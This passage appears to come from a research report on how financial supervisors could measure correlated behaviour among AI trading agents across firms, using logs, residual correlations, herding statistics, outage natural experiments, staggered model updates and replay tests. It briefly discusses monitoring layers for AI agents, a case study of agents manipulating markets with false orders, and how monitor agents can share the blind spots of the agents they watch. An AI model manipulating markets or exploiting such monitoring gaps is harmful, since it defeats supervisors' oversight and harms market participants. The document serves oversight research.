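Business customers' contracts also commonly forbid the provider to use their data for anything except supplying and protecting the service. Under zero-retention terms, the provider does not keep prompts and answers after handling a request, so a supervisor who asks for them the next day will have no text to compare. The provider may still be able to keep simple counts. For example, it could record that a model version received 28 copies of the same public statement and recommended selling in 26 cases, then discard the text. It would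 have to do the counting while handling the requests, with the customers' permission or under a legal duty.

Because the count might implicate the provider's own model, a supervisor could ask the firms for the same counts and investigate any difference.

### Proposals for monitoring and disclosure

*The Agentic Regulator*, by Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), goes furthest towards continuous monitoring. It proposes four layers: controls beside each model would act within milliseconds, each firm would enforce its own policies, regulators would run agents that analyse anonymised data from many institutions for signs of systemic risk, and independent auditors would check the system. A case study describes how these layers could stop trading agents from manipulating a market with false orders.

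The regulators' layer is the most relevant to correlated behaviour. Its data could not be fully anonymous, because a supervisor needs to know whether today's forty agents are the same as last month's. Persistent codes like those in the US database would allow this. The regulators' agents could also share the weaknesses of the agents they monitor. If they ran on the dominant provider's model, they might interpret the central bank's statement in the same way and fail to flag the sales as unusual. Kurshan and colleagues recommend diverse components, although models from different companies also share many errors.

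Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, rely more on disclosure. They want firms to log the vendor's model version for every production request and to disclose which data sources and models they share with other firms. Firms would also have the right to rerun a vendor's decision software on altered inputs, without access to the model's internal parameters. The disclosures would help supervisors map shared dependencies but would not show whether the agents acted alike.

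Aldridge and Krawciw's paper includes a simulation in which the chance that two agents lose money together rises from 39.2 per cent in calm markets to 79.3 per cent under stress. They explain that they chose these figures first and then set its parameters to reproduce them, so the simulation illustrates how a shared signal could raise joint losses but provides no evidence of how large the effect is. More usefully, they found that of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

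### Incident reports that cover one system at a time

Outside finance, authorities plan to rely heavily on incident reports, which can miss events involving many agents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. According to *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026), the draft guidelines on Article 73 assume that an incident comes from one failure in one system. The EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, so there is still time to address the problem.

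Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, for example, reacted to one another until prices rose without any explicit coordination. An investigator looking at one station would find its software responding to competitors' prices, as the owner intended.

A similar case could arise in electricity supply. Suppose thirty suppliers use agents to control customers' heating, and a price alert leads each agent to switch off 10 megawatts of heating at the same moment. The grid suddenly loses 300 megawatts of demand, and some equipment trips. No supplier's agent has malfunctioned, and losing 10 megawatts alone would not cause trouble. The authority might receive no reports, or it might receive thirty without anyone connecting them.

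Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidelines to recognise harm that comes from interactions and harm that builds up from many small events. They also call for confidential reporting by users, researchers and whistleblowers. This would help where an outsider, such as the grid operator, sees the combined effect before any supplier does. Reports would be easier to connect if they included the exact time, the model version and the event that triggered the agent. Even then, most reports would arrive only after the harm was visible, whereas logs or regular totals could show agents acting in similar ways at the same time before anything failed.

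## Measuring whether agents at different firms act together

A supervisor with comparable logs can measure correlated behaviour by removing each agent's response to public facts and checking whether the remaining behaviour is still correlated across firms. With enough records, this gives a usable estimate of how closely agents usually act alike. Using the same statistics for a live alarm is much harder, because a supervisor who tests a thousand time windows a day can expect thousands of false alarms for every real event. Market data alone can show that many firms traded together, but logs also show what information each agent had and when.

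### From log entries to residual correlations

The supervisor first turns each log into a series of comparable actions. For the forty bond managers, the action could be an agent's net sales of ten-year government bonds, as a percentage of the largest sale it can make without a person's approval. Manager 17's agent tried to sell €60 million and had a limit of €100 million, so its action counts as 60. A purchase counts as a negative number and a decision to do nothing as zero. Using percentages stops a few large funds from dominating any total.

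Next, the supervisor chooses a time window. All thirty-three sales took place between 14:00 and 14:06, so a six-minute window starting with the central bank's statement captures them. A one-minute window would have missed Manager 17, whose agent placed its order 66 seconds after receiving the statement.

The supervisor then estimates how each agent normally responds to public facts, using a separate regression for each agent:

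action = a + b × surprise + residual

Here the surprise is the central bank's new inflation forecast minus the forecast economists expected, in tenths of a percentage point. The residual is the part of the action that the surprise does not explain. The table gives invented figures for two managers after six statements, the last of which is the 14:00 statement.

| Statement | Surprise | Manager 17: sales | Predicted | Residual | Manager 23: sales | Predicted | Residual |
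|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −20 | −20 | 0 | −25 | −30 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 10 | −5 | 15 | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 4 | 0 | −5 | 10 | −15 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 25 | −25 | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| 6 | 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The two managers' sales have a correlation of 0.81, but their residuals have a correlation of only 0.38. Much of the apparent agreement came from both agents selling on bad news, as any bond trader might. Six statements are far too few to rule out chance, so a real estimate would need many more windows. The researcher should also fit each regression on one set of scenarios and calculate the residuals on another, as Ross and colleagues describe, because a regression fits its own data too well.

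A real regression would include more variables, such as recent prices and the fund's own cash and holdings. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, agents started with identical portfolios, so they hit cash and inventory limits at similar times and reacted alike whatever model they used. Logs record holdings, so a supervisor can control for this effect.

Finally, the supervisor repeats the calculation for all 780 pairs of the forty managers and finds, say, an average residual correlation of 0.30. The supervisor should also look at the individual pairs, because groups that trade in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, just as they do in a total.

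### How many independent decision-makers remain

An average correlation of 0.30 may sound modest, but it greatly reduces the effective number of decision-makers. For N agents with an average correlation of r, the number is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The effective number of independent agents is the variance of one agent's action divided by the variance of the group's average action. For the forty managers, it is 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3), or about 3.1. For two hundred agents with the same correlation, it is 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.3), or about 3.3. Adding more agents hardly raises this number, which can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between agents' actions.

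Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be almost impossible to notice in a single pair, makes 200 agents equivalent to about 18 independent ones. The formula weights all agents equally, so the true figure is usually lower if a few funds do most of the trading.

### Testing the result by shuffling labels

Suppose the twelve managers outside the dominant provider are split evenly between three models. Then 396 of the 780 pairs share a model and 384 do not. If the average residual correlation is 0.38 for pairs that share a model and 0.22 for the rest, the supervisor needs to know whether a gap of 0.16 could arise by chance.

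The 780 pairs overlap, like Ross and colleagues' 21 pairs, so a standard significance test would overstate the evidence. To avoid this, the supervisor can leave every agent's residuals unchanged, shuffle the forty model names at random and recalculate the gap. Suppose that 120 out of 10,000 shuffles produce a gap of at least 0.16. The real arrangement counts as one more possibility, so the p-value is 121 / 10,001, or about 1.2 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but this does not prove that the model caused it, since managers with the same model may also share a vendor.

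The supervisor can shuffle other labels to test other claims:

- Shuffling the dates separately for each firm tests whether the firms act together at all. It preserves each firm's habits but breaks the link between what different firms did at the same moment.
- Shuffling firm names within each window tests whether particular firms repeatedly act together. The total sold in each window stays the same.

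If an agent spreads a sale over several windows, its residuals in neighbouring windows are related. The supervisor should then shuffle whole days, because shuffling single windows would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Counting buyers and sellers

Correlation requires a long record of each agent's behaviour, which may not exist if firms keep changing model versions. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, introduced a measure that needs only the number of buyers and sellers in each period:

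herding = |B / (B + S) − p| − AF

B is the number of managers who bought an asset, S is the number who sold it, and p is the share of buyers across all assets the managers traded in that period. AF, the adjustment factor, is the gap independent decisions would produce by chance.

Suppose that, of the seven managers that did not sell, two bought ten-year bonds and five did not trade. Buyers then make up 2 of the 35 managers that traded, or 0.057. If half of the managers' trades across all bonds were purchases, p is 0.5 and the gap is 0.443. Thirty-five independent traders would produce an average gap of 0.068, and subtracting this gives a herding measure of 0.375.

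That is very high compared with the original study, in which Lakonishok and colleagues examined the quarterly holdings of 341 US pension fund managers from 1985 to 1989 and found an average of 0.027. If purchases and sales are equally common overall, this means 52.7 per cent of the managers trading a typical stock trade in one direction and 47.3 per cent in the other. The average was 0.061 for the smallest stocks and 0.016 for the largest.

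The measure suits markets where agents trade each asset rarely or have short histories. It also needs less sensitive data, because the numbers of buyers and sellers are simple sums that firms could supply through secure aggregation. Correlation is better when trade size matters, or when a supervisor wants to know which firms act together.

The measure can almost entirely miss herding that affects all bonds at once, because p shifts too. Suppose the statement made the forty managers sell bonds of every maturity, so that only a tenth of all their bond trades were purchases. Then p is 0.1, the gap for ten-year bonds is 0.043, the adjustment factor is 0.041, and the herding measure falls to 0.002, even though the managers are selling together. Lakonishok and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect herding across the whole stock market. A supervisor could avoid this problem by taking p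 from ordinary days.

*Why you should not use the LSV herding measure* (Jurkatis, 2022), a Bank of England staff paper, shows that the measure also depends on the number of traders. In one simulation, some assets were more attractive than others but traders chose independently. The average measure rose from 2.6 per cent with 10 traders to 5.6 per cent with 100, although the way they chose had not changed. A supervisor comparing a bond traded by ten agents with one traded by a hundred could mistake such an increase for a difference in behaviour. In simulations where some traders herded, the measure underestimated the herding by 20 to 100 per cent.

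Jurkatis found that an older statistic, the binomial variance test, detected herding more reliably. For each asset or window, with N = B + S traders, it uses

(B − pN)² / (Np(1 − p))

Independent traders produce an average of 1, while the forty managers' ten-year bond trades produce 27.5 when p is 0.5. Neither statistic can show whether the managers copied one another or responded to the same news.

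### August 2007: a joint sale seen through public prices

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used quantitative models to choose shares suffered record losses. The funds bought some shares and bet against others, so the effects of general market movements should have largely cancelled out. Share prices overall moved relatively little on 7 and 8 August, when many of the losses occurred.

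Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy on public prices. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The strategy normally makes money when prices reverse, and it loses when they keep moving in the same direction, as they do when someone is selling a large portfolio.

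The simulated strategy lost 1.16 per cent on 7 August, 2.83 per cent on 8 August and 2.86 per cent on 9 August, then gained 5.92 per cent on 10 August. The standard deviation of its daily returns in 2006 was 0.52 per cent. Khandani and Lo concluded that one or more funds had probably sold a large portfolio quickly, which moved prices against funds with similar holdings and led them to sell too.

Khandani and Lo (2008) used more detailed data in a follow-up study. For each day, they measured how well five common criteria for picking shares explained which shares people traded. If funds that used these criteria were all selling, the criteria should explain more of the trading than usual. The proportion explained had not passed 5 per cent before July, but rose above 10 per cent in early August.

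Market data can show that funds sold together, and can date the sales closely, but Khandani and Lo could not establish what started them. One fund might have had to raise cash, or several managers might have separately decided to reduce their borrowing. Only the second would have been correlated behaviour from the start. With logs, a supervisor could have seen who sold first and whether a lender's demand, a loss limit or a forecast triggered each sale.

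In their first paper, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened. A year later they withdrew that claim, saying that even those directly involved might not have been fully aware of the wider situation.

Logs would be even more useful for studying AI agents than for studying the funds Khandani and Lo examined. They could simulate the funds' trading because researchers had already published strategies of that kind. A language model's trading strategy has no published formula and can change with the prompt. Without logs, a supervisor would have to guess both the model and its instructions to simulate an agent's trading.

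### Windows that are too long or too short

A supervisor who looked only at weekly returns would have missed the August 2007 episode, because the simulated strategy lost just 0.43 per cent over the week. Khandani and Lo used daily returns in their first paper and dated the start of the losses to 7 August. In the follow-up, they used five-minute prices and found heavy selling on the morning of 6 August and a smaller burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30. A five-minute version of the strategy still made money across all shares on 1 August, so its daily total would not have revealed that burst.

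The length of the window can also change the conclusions about who herds and when. *Short–Term Herding of Institutional Traders* (Kremer and Nautz, 2011) found day-to-day herding in data on every transaction that financial institutions made in the German stock market. Unlike studies of quarterly data, it did not find that herding was stronger in small companies' shares or at times of market stress.

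Very short windows separate responses to the same event. If one agent responds to a statement in twenty seconds and another in three minutes, their responses fall in different one-minute windows, which lowers the measured correlation. Finance researchers call this the Epps effect. A supervisor can reduce it by starting each window when news arrives and by comparing several window lengths chosen in advance. If the supervisor tries many lengths and reports only the highest correlation, the result will be too high.

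Clock errors have a similar effect. If two agents act at the same moment but their clocks differ by d minutes, the chance that their actions fall in the same window of w minutes is

1 − d/w

With a two-minute error and six-minute windows, the chance is two-thirds. If neighbouring windows are otherwise unrelated, a true correlation of 0.30 would be measured as about 0.20. If every pair of the forty managers had an error of this size, their effective number would seem to be 4.5 instead of 3.1.

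A supervisor can look for clock errors by comparing one agent's actions with those of another agent a few minutes later. If Manager 23 always seems to sell two minutes after Manager 17, its clock may be two minutes fast, or its agent may be responding to the earlier sale. The trading venue's timestamps would show which explanation is correct.

### Correlations that appear only in a crisis

An average over ordinary days can hide a correlation that appears only under stress. Kohli reports that from 1990 to 2022, the share returns of 20 large US companies had an average correlation of 0.18 on calm days and 0.48 on the most volatile tenth of days. If forty agents' actions followed the same pattern, they would be equivalent to five decision-makers on calm days and two under stress. If nine-tenths of the windows were calm, the overall average correlation would be 0.21, which would imply more than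 four decision-makers.

One solution is to measure stressed windows separately, but there are few of them. By Kohli's formula, the relative standard error of the effective number is about √(2/T), where T is the number of windows. The error is 10 per cent with 200 windows but 50 per cent with eight, so an estimate of two from eight windows could easily mean one or three. The formula also assumes that the windows are independent and that the agents' total follows a bell curve, which is least likely in a crisis.

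The correlation between agents' trades can rise in a crisis even if the agents follow the same rule as before. Suppose that an agent's response to news has a variance of 1 and its other reasons for trading have a variance of 4. If every agent responds to the news in the same way, the correlation between any two is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If the news shocks then double in size, the variance of the response rises to 4 and the correlation to 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. Removing the agents' response to public news should eliminate this increase if the regression describes that response correctly.

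### Controls that remove too little or too much

A regression can include the fact that agents responded to and still get the shape of their response wrong. If every agent ignores small surprises and sells heavily after large ones, a straight line will underestimate all their sales after a large surprise. Their residuals will then rise together and exaggerate the correlation. The supervisor should therefore allow for thresholds and curves in the regression.

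Controlling for too much is just as risky, because it can remove the correlation the supervisor is looking for. For example, the price of the bonds fell during the window, at 14:03, partly because the agents were selling. Controlling for that fall would make their sales look like a reaction to it, and most of the correlation would disappear. The supervisor should control only for facts that were public before the window opened, or for news that the agents could not have influenced.

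Subtracting the average action of all forty agents distorts the measurement even more. This is a common way to remove influences that affect every agent, but it forces the residuals in each window to add up to zero. If the agents' residuals have equal variance, their average pairwise correlation must be −1/39, or about −0.03, however closely the agents act together.

Using AI to measure the news can hide some of the correlation a supervisor is looking for. A supervisor might include in the regression a language model's score of how bad the central bank's statement was for bonds. If the scoring model misinterprets the statement in the same way as the agents' model, controlling for the score will remove the effect of that shared mistake along with the effect of the news. Switching to another company's model may not solve this. Kohli cites research in which two leading models' scores of market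 sentiment had a correlation of 0.78. The gap between a published figure and economists' forecasts is a safer measure, though it leaves out the wording of the statement.

No set of controls is perfect, so the supervisor should report the correlation with several sets. If it is 0.81 without controls, 0.38 after allowing for the inflation surprise and 0.35 after adding holdings and earlier prices, the remaining correlation probably does not depend much on which of these public facts the regression includes. If it falls to zero only when the regression includes prices during the window, controlling for those prices may have removed a real effect.

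### False alarms and missed events

An eight-hour trading day contains eighty six-minute windows. A supervisor who tested each window for a dozen or so bonds would run about 1,000 tests a day. At the 1 per cent level, about ten would raise a false alarm on an ordinary day. Over 250 trading days, that makes about 2,500 false alarms against perhaps one real event, so even if the test always detected that event, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be real.

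A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real events. The table shows this trade-off for a test statistic that follows a bell curve on ordinary days. A moderate event raises the statistic by four standard deviations and a large event by six.

| Significance level | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting a moderate event | Chance of detecting a large event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 95% | Almost 100% |
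| 0.1% | 250 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 25 | 61% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 2.5 | 40% | 96% |
| 0.0004% | 1 | 32% | 94% |

If the supervisor limited false alarms to one a year, it would miss two out of three moderate events. Large events would still be fairly easy to detect, but by then everyone might already have noticed the price fall.

Interpreting these figures also requires knowing how the agents behave on an ordinary day. If the forty agents each have a 30 per cent chance of selling and decide independently, thirty-three sales are seven standard deviations above the average. But if their decisions always have a correlation of 0.30, the standard deviation rises from 2.9 to 10.3, and thirty-three sales are only two standard deviations above the average. A test that assumed independence would repeatedly flag the agents' normal behaviour, so the supervisor should set the threshold from past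 windows of the same kind.

Testing fewer windows also reduces false alarms. If the supervisor tested only the 100 most important announcements each year, the 1 per cent level would produce about one false alarm a year. But this would miss events like August 2007, when funds suffered large losses without any major market news. Requiring an alarm in two consecutive windows would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss the forty managers, who had finished selling within one window.

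Adding detectors may reduce errors less than a supervisor hopes, because detectors that use the same logs or run on the same model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If two detectors each gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of windows and their errors were independent, both would give one in only 0.01 per cent of windows. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a "non-diversifiable detection floor" for systems that monitor groups of agents. Their result is theoretical and uses illustrative numbers, and they leave fitting their model to market data as an open problem.

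False alarms are much less of a problem if the supervisor wants to know how closely agents usually act together rather than catch an event as it happens. The supervisor could pool a few years of windows and update the estimate every quarter. Four tests a year at the 1 per cent level would produce one false alarm every 25 years on average.

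## Telling a common signal from a shared model or a shared assumption

A supervisor cannot tell from agents' actions alone why agents at different firms acted alike. The agents may have reacted to the same news, run the same model or shared an assumption that came from similar training. A supervisor can separate these causes by comparing pairs of agents, studying outages and model updates, or replaying recorded decisions with one input changed. Only replay tests can directly expose an assumption that different companies' models share. The best evidence from real markets comes from ChatGPT outages, but it concerns people who consult a chatbot, not agents that trade by themselves.

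### The reflection problem

Agents can act alike because they respond to similar information or because they affect one another. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered both possibilities in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The economist Charles Manski named the difficulty of telling the two apart the reflection problem. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), he asked when a researcher who observes only people's behaviour can tell whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. The researcher cannot do so without already knowing who belongs to which group, and often cannot even with that knowledge.

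The reflection problem is named after a mirror. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch a person and their reflection move together and not know whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both. Manski adds that watching any number of people and their reflections would not settle the matter (*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, a lecture, 2006).

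A simple version of Manski's model shows why. Suppose that each of the forty bond managers' agents sells an amount that depends on the surprise in the central bank's statement and on what the other agents do:

agent's sale = c × surprise + β × average sale

If all forty follow this rule, the average sale is c × surprise / (1 − β). With c = 20 and β = 0, the agents ignore one another, and a surprise of 2 leads to an average sale of €40 million. With c = 10 and β = 0.5, they react half as strongly to the news but also follow the group, and the average is again €40 million. Both pairs of values give the same average after every statement, so a longer record would not help tell them apart.

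The two cases call for different responses, however. Suppose the supervisor stopped twenty of the forty agents from selling. The other twenty would still sell €40 million each if the agents ignored one another, but only about €27 million each if they followed the group.

Logs make it easier to rule out copying. If Manager 17's agent last read a price before any other agent had placed an order, it cannot have copied their sales. It may still have sold because it expected the others to sell, as some of Anand and colleagues' simulated investors did.

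After ruling out imitation, a supervisor still has to tell a common signal from a shared model or a shared assumption. Manski uses the term "correlated effects" for cases where people act alike because they face similar circumstances or have similar characteristics. For agents, the circumstances are the common signal, and the characteristics are the model and its assumptions.

Manski's 1991 draft of the paper lists three sources of evidence: controlled experiments, people's statements about why they acted, and records of behaviour. A model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, so a supervisor has to rely on records and experiments.

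### Comparing agents that share a model with agents that do not

If a shared model makes agents act alike, two agents on the same model should be more correlated than two on different models. Ross and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They divide each agent's residual into three parts:

residual = family part + environment part + agent's own part

All agents on models from the same family share the family part, which comes from the models' design and training. All agents in the market share the environment part, whatever their model. The part specific to each agent is noise.

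If F, E and A are the variances of the three parts, the correlations between two agents' residuals are

same family: (F + E) / (F + E + A)

different families: E / (F + E + A)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the family's share of the variance, F / (F + E + A).

Suppose a supervisor studies the agents of forty equity funds and finds an average residual correlation of 0.40 between agents from the same model family and 0.28 between agents from different families. The shared family then accounts for 0.12 of the residual variance, the shared environment for 0.28, and factors specific to each agent for the remaining 0.60. If all forty funds used one family, they would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent decision-makers, compared with only about 3.4 if each used a different family.

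The supervisor can divide the environment's share further by checking which pairs also use the same data feed. If half of the pairs of each type share a feed, the averages might break down like this:

| | Same data feed | Different data feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same model family | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Different model families | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Sharing a family adds 0.12 in both columns, and sharing a feed adds 0.10 in both rows. If sharing a family added 0.20 with a shared feed but only 0.04 without one, the more likely cause would be how models in that family interpret the feed, perhaps because of the feed's formatting.

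This comparison needs enough pairs in all four cells. If every fund on the dominant model also bought the same feed through the same vendor, two cells would be empty, and the supervisor could not separate the model's effect from the feed's. Manski's draft includes a general form of this problem, in which a researcher cannot measure a group's influence if the characteristic that defines the group also determines the circumstances that affect its members directly.

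### How a shared assumption ends up in the wrong column

Pairs that share neither a family nor a feed still have a correlation of 0.23. This could come from public news that reached every fund or from an assumption that all the models share. Ross and colleagues' formula cannot separate these explanations, because it treats the family parts as independent of one another and so counts anything that different families share as environment.

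That assumption fits poorly with other evidence. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and Ross and colleagues found strong correlations between capable models from different providers in their own trading test.

To see how much this matters, let M be the share of the variance that comes from the models and k the correlation between two families' parts. The correlation is then M + E for pairs in the same family and kM + E for other pairs, with E now standing for the environment's share. Very different combinations produce exactly 0.40 and 0.28:

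| Correlation between families' parts (k) | Models' share (M) | Environment's share (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0 |

The models explain less than a third of the correlation between agents in the same family in the first row, and all of it in the last. The supervisor can only conclude that the models' contribution to this correlation lies between 0.12 and 0.40. In his lecture, Manski recommends reporting such a range first, then showing which extra assumptions would narrow it. He warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

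The uncertainty does not affect the decision on whether funds should spread themselves across the existing families, since doing so would lower the correlation only from 0.40 to 0.28 in all three rows. It matters if the supervisor is considering other remedies. Asking providers to correct a shared assumption, for example, could remove most of the correlation in the last row but would do little in the first.

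### What happened when ChatGPT went down

An outage of a shared model is a natural experiment. It removes one possible cause of uniform trading without the researcher's intervention and leaves others, such as news, in place. If trading becomes less uniform during the outage, the model probably contributed to the uniformity.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) used this method in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, the study that the Financial Stability Board cites. They studied eight ChatGPT outages, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours, during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that trading volume fell by roughly 10 per cent of its average level. The fall began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. The fall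 was larger for companies that had news that day.

In the published 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues also report a stronger effect for companies with more short-term institutional investors. The variance of returns fell during the outages too, but none of this shows that the investors had been trading alike.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) tests for this more directly. It compares trading in 2,340 US shares during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. The outages lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. Trades by retail investors (members of the public) fell by about 6 per cent.

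Share prices also moved together less when ChatGPT was down. Within industries, the strongest common movement explained 14.1 per cent of the variation in five-minute returns during outages and 20.8 per cent at other times. The volatility common to all shares fell by 27.5 per cent, while the volatility specific to each company fell by 12.1 per cent. We would expect this if using ChatGPT had led many people to make similar trades.

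The evidence from the trades is weaker. If ChatGPT pushed retail investors to the same side of the market, their orders for a given share should have become more evenly split between buying and selling during outages, but the split did not change significantly. The balance did vary more from one five-minute interval to the next. Across the whole market, the common movement in retail orders changed in the expected direction, but not significantly. The study has more than 1.5 million observations, but they come from only 21 outages. As Xiaoxue He acknowledges, it also includes no prompts, answers or individual accounts, so it cannot connect anyone's use of ChatGPT to a trade.

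Other researchers compared trades with an AI-based estimate of whether information about a company was good or bad. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), retail trades began to follow this estimate almost immediately after ChatGPT's release and followed it less closely during outages. This pattern is better evidence of the model's influence than a fall in trading volume, because it concerns the direction of the trades.

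A competing explanation is that investors who follow an AI's answers are partly responding to a common signal that the AI has passed on. CUHK Business School quotes Professor Wu, who co-wrote a study of the questions investors put to a generative AI platform, as saying that AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". Wu adds that people who trust the answers may still act on them together and push up a share's price.

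### What outages cannot separate

Outages are most informative if their timing has nothing to do with the market. A surge of worried investors could overload a service, causing an outage that coincides with unusual trading. Xiaoxue He found a stated technical cause for 11 of the 21 outages, such as software bugs and power failures at data centres, and none of these causes had a plausible link to share prices. The results for trading activity also held when days with major economic announcements were excluded.

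Because people may switch to another chatbot during an outage, the study treats its estimates as conservative. But if the other chatbot shares ChatGPT's assumptions, people who switch will keep making the same trades, and the researcher will attribute their agreement to the news. A researcher can therefore use an outage at one company to measure only the effect that company's model has beyond that of the others.

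Outages that affect several AI providers at once could help make this distinction. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, by LeCompte, describes a March 2026 paper in which Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic distinguish severe outages at a single provider from outages at several. The paper covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. It studies how share prices react to news, but a supervisor could use the same design to study correlation between agents. If agents kept acting alike when one provider failed and stopped only when several did, the providers' models had probably been giving similar advice.

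A person can trade without a chatbot, but a trading agent usually does nothing without its model, so an outage does not show what the agent would have done with the same news. If the agent switches to a backup model, however, its log shows what it decided under each model with the same prompt, holdings and limits, which is close to a controlled comparison.

### Updates that reach firms on different dates

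A change of model version is often more useful than an outage, because the agents keep trading. Suppose 24 of the 40 equity funds use the same model. Twelve move to a new version in March and the other twelve in June. Between those dates, the two groups run different versions. If the version matters, the correlation between funds in different groups should fall in March and recover in June.

| Period | Early movers paired with late movers | Pairs on different model families |
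|---|---|---|
| Before March | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| March to June | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| After June | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The correlation between early and late movers fell by 0.09 in March. For pairs on different model families, which the update did not affect, it fell by 0.01, so the supervisor would attribute about 0.08 of the drop to the version. The recovery in June supports this explanation, because a coincidental change in the market would also have had to reverse then.

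The supervisor needs the exact date on which each fund changed version, which the funds' logs should contain. The gap between the dates also has to be long enough to estimate the correlations precisely. Three months contain about 60 trading days, so with one observation a day, the standard error of a single pair's correlation would be more than 0.1, which is larger than the effect itself. Averaging over the 144 pairs of early and late movers helps, but less than averaging over 144 independent pairs would, because each fund appears in several pairs.

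When funds choose when to update, those that update early may differ in other ways from those that update late. For example, a cautious fund might delay the new version and also trade less before a risky period. Having the provider set the date avoids this problem, but if it updates every customer on the same day, there are no late updaters to compare with the early ones. The best case is probably a provider that updates customers in randomly chosen groups, as software companies often do to limit the damage from bugs.

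An update reveals only the effect of what changed. Successive versions usually share much of their training, so an update won't reveal an assumption that both versions share. In the example, the family accounts for 0.12 of the correlation. The version accounts for 0.08 of that, and the other 0.04 comes from what both versions share. The effect of assumptions common to all the families can't be separated from the rest of the 0.28.

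### Replaying the same afternoon with one change

A replay test is the only one of the three methods in which the supervisor controls the common signal. The supervisor can change one input at a time and keep the rest the same. If models from several companies react similarly to a detail that should not matter, shared news cannot explain it, because the supervisor supplied the news.

Suppose a supervisor reruns the forty bond managers' decisions from 14:00, twenty times each, and finds these averages:

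| What the supervisor changes | Average number of agents that sell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 |
| Replaces the news feed's copy with the central bank's own text | 32 |
| Replaces the vendors' templates with one plain instruction | 30 |
| Moves the 28 agents on the dominant model to a smaller provider's model | 31 |
| Rewrites one ambiguous phrase to say plainly that no rate rise is planned | 11 |

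The phrase makes a large difference whichever company's model reads it, while the feed, the templates and the dominant model make little. Either the phrase really was bad news for bonds, or the models share a mistaken way of reading it. To find out which, the supervisor could show the original statement to experienced bond traders. If most of them would also have sold, the phrase was a common signal. If few would have, the models probably share an assumption. The comparison is imperfect because human traders share assumptions too.

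If the number of sales had fallen to 13 when the 28 agents changed models, the supervisor would have suspected a flaw in the dominant model instead.

A supervisor can test a suspected assumption more precisely with invented inputs. To find out whether models treat any hint of inflation as a reason to sell long bonds, the supervisor could write statements that mention inflation but make clear that it will not affect interest rates. A second set would contain the same facts without the word "inflation". If models from all four providers sell only after the first set, they are reacting to the word rather than the facts. This method can only test assumptions the supervisor has already thought of.

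Changing one input at a time can also mislead. Suppose an agent sells because its template includes an instruction to sell on any hint of higher rates and its model classifies the phrase as such a hint. Changing either the template or the model prevents the sale, so each looks like the whole cause. If either one alone would have led to a sale, changing only one has no effect, and neither looks like a cause. The supervisor should therefore also test changing inputs in pairs.

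### Obstacles to a faithful replay

A replay needs more data than the specified logs usually contain. The firm has to keep the full text of each document as well as its fingerprint. The replay also has to give the agent the same holdings, prices and valuations that its tools returned in the original run. If the agent makes a new request, the log will not contain a response.

Retired versions are harder to test, because a supervisor can do so only if the provider has kept a working copy. Testing a successor instead might give the wrong answer, as Hansen and Lee's experiment with swapped colours showed for two versions of Claude. The successor may also have learned from its training data what happened to bond prices after the statement. Supervisors could require providers to keep retired versions available for as long as firms must keep order records. A cheaper option is to run a standard set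 of scenarios on every version while it is in service and store the answers. The problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy.

A replay also has to allow for random variation in a model's answers. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of selling, an estimate of that chance has a standard error of 18 percentage points with five runs and 4 points with 100. Randomness also lowers the measured correlation between two agents' answers. If half of the variance in single answers is random, a correlation of 0.60 between the agents' underlying tendencies will appear as 0.30. Averaging each agent's answers over five runs raises the measured correlation to 0.50, and averaging over twenty raises it to 0.57.

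Ross and colleagues averaged each model's answers, so their correlations describe the models' tendencies. Single trades by the same models would probably be less correlated. Averaging is the right way to find a shared assumption, but it exaggerates how uniformly agents will act in a market, where each decides only once.

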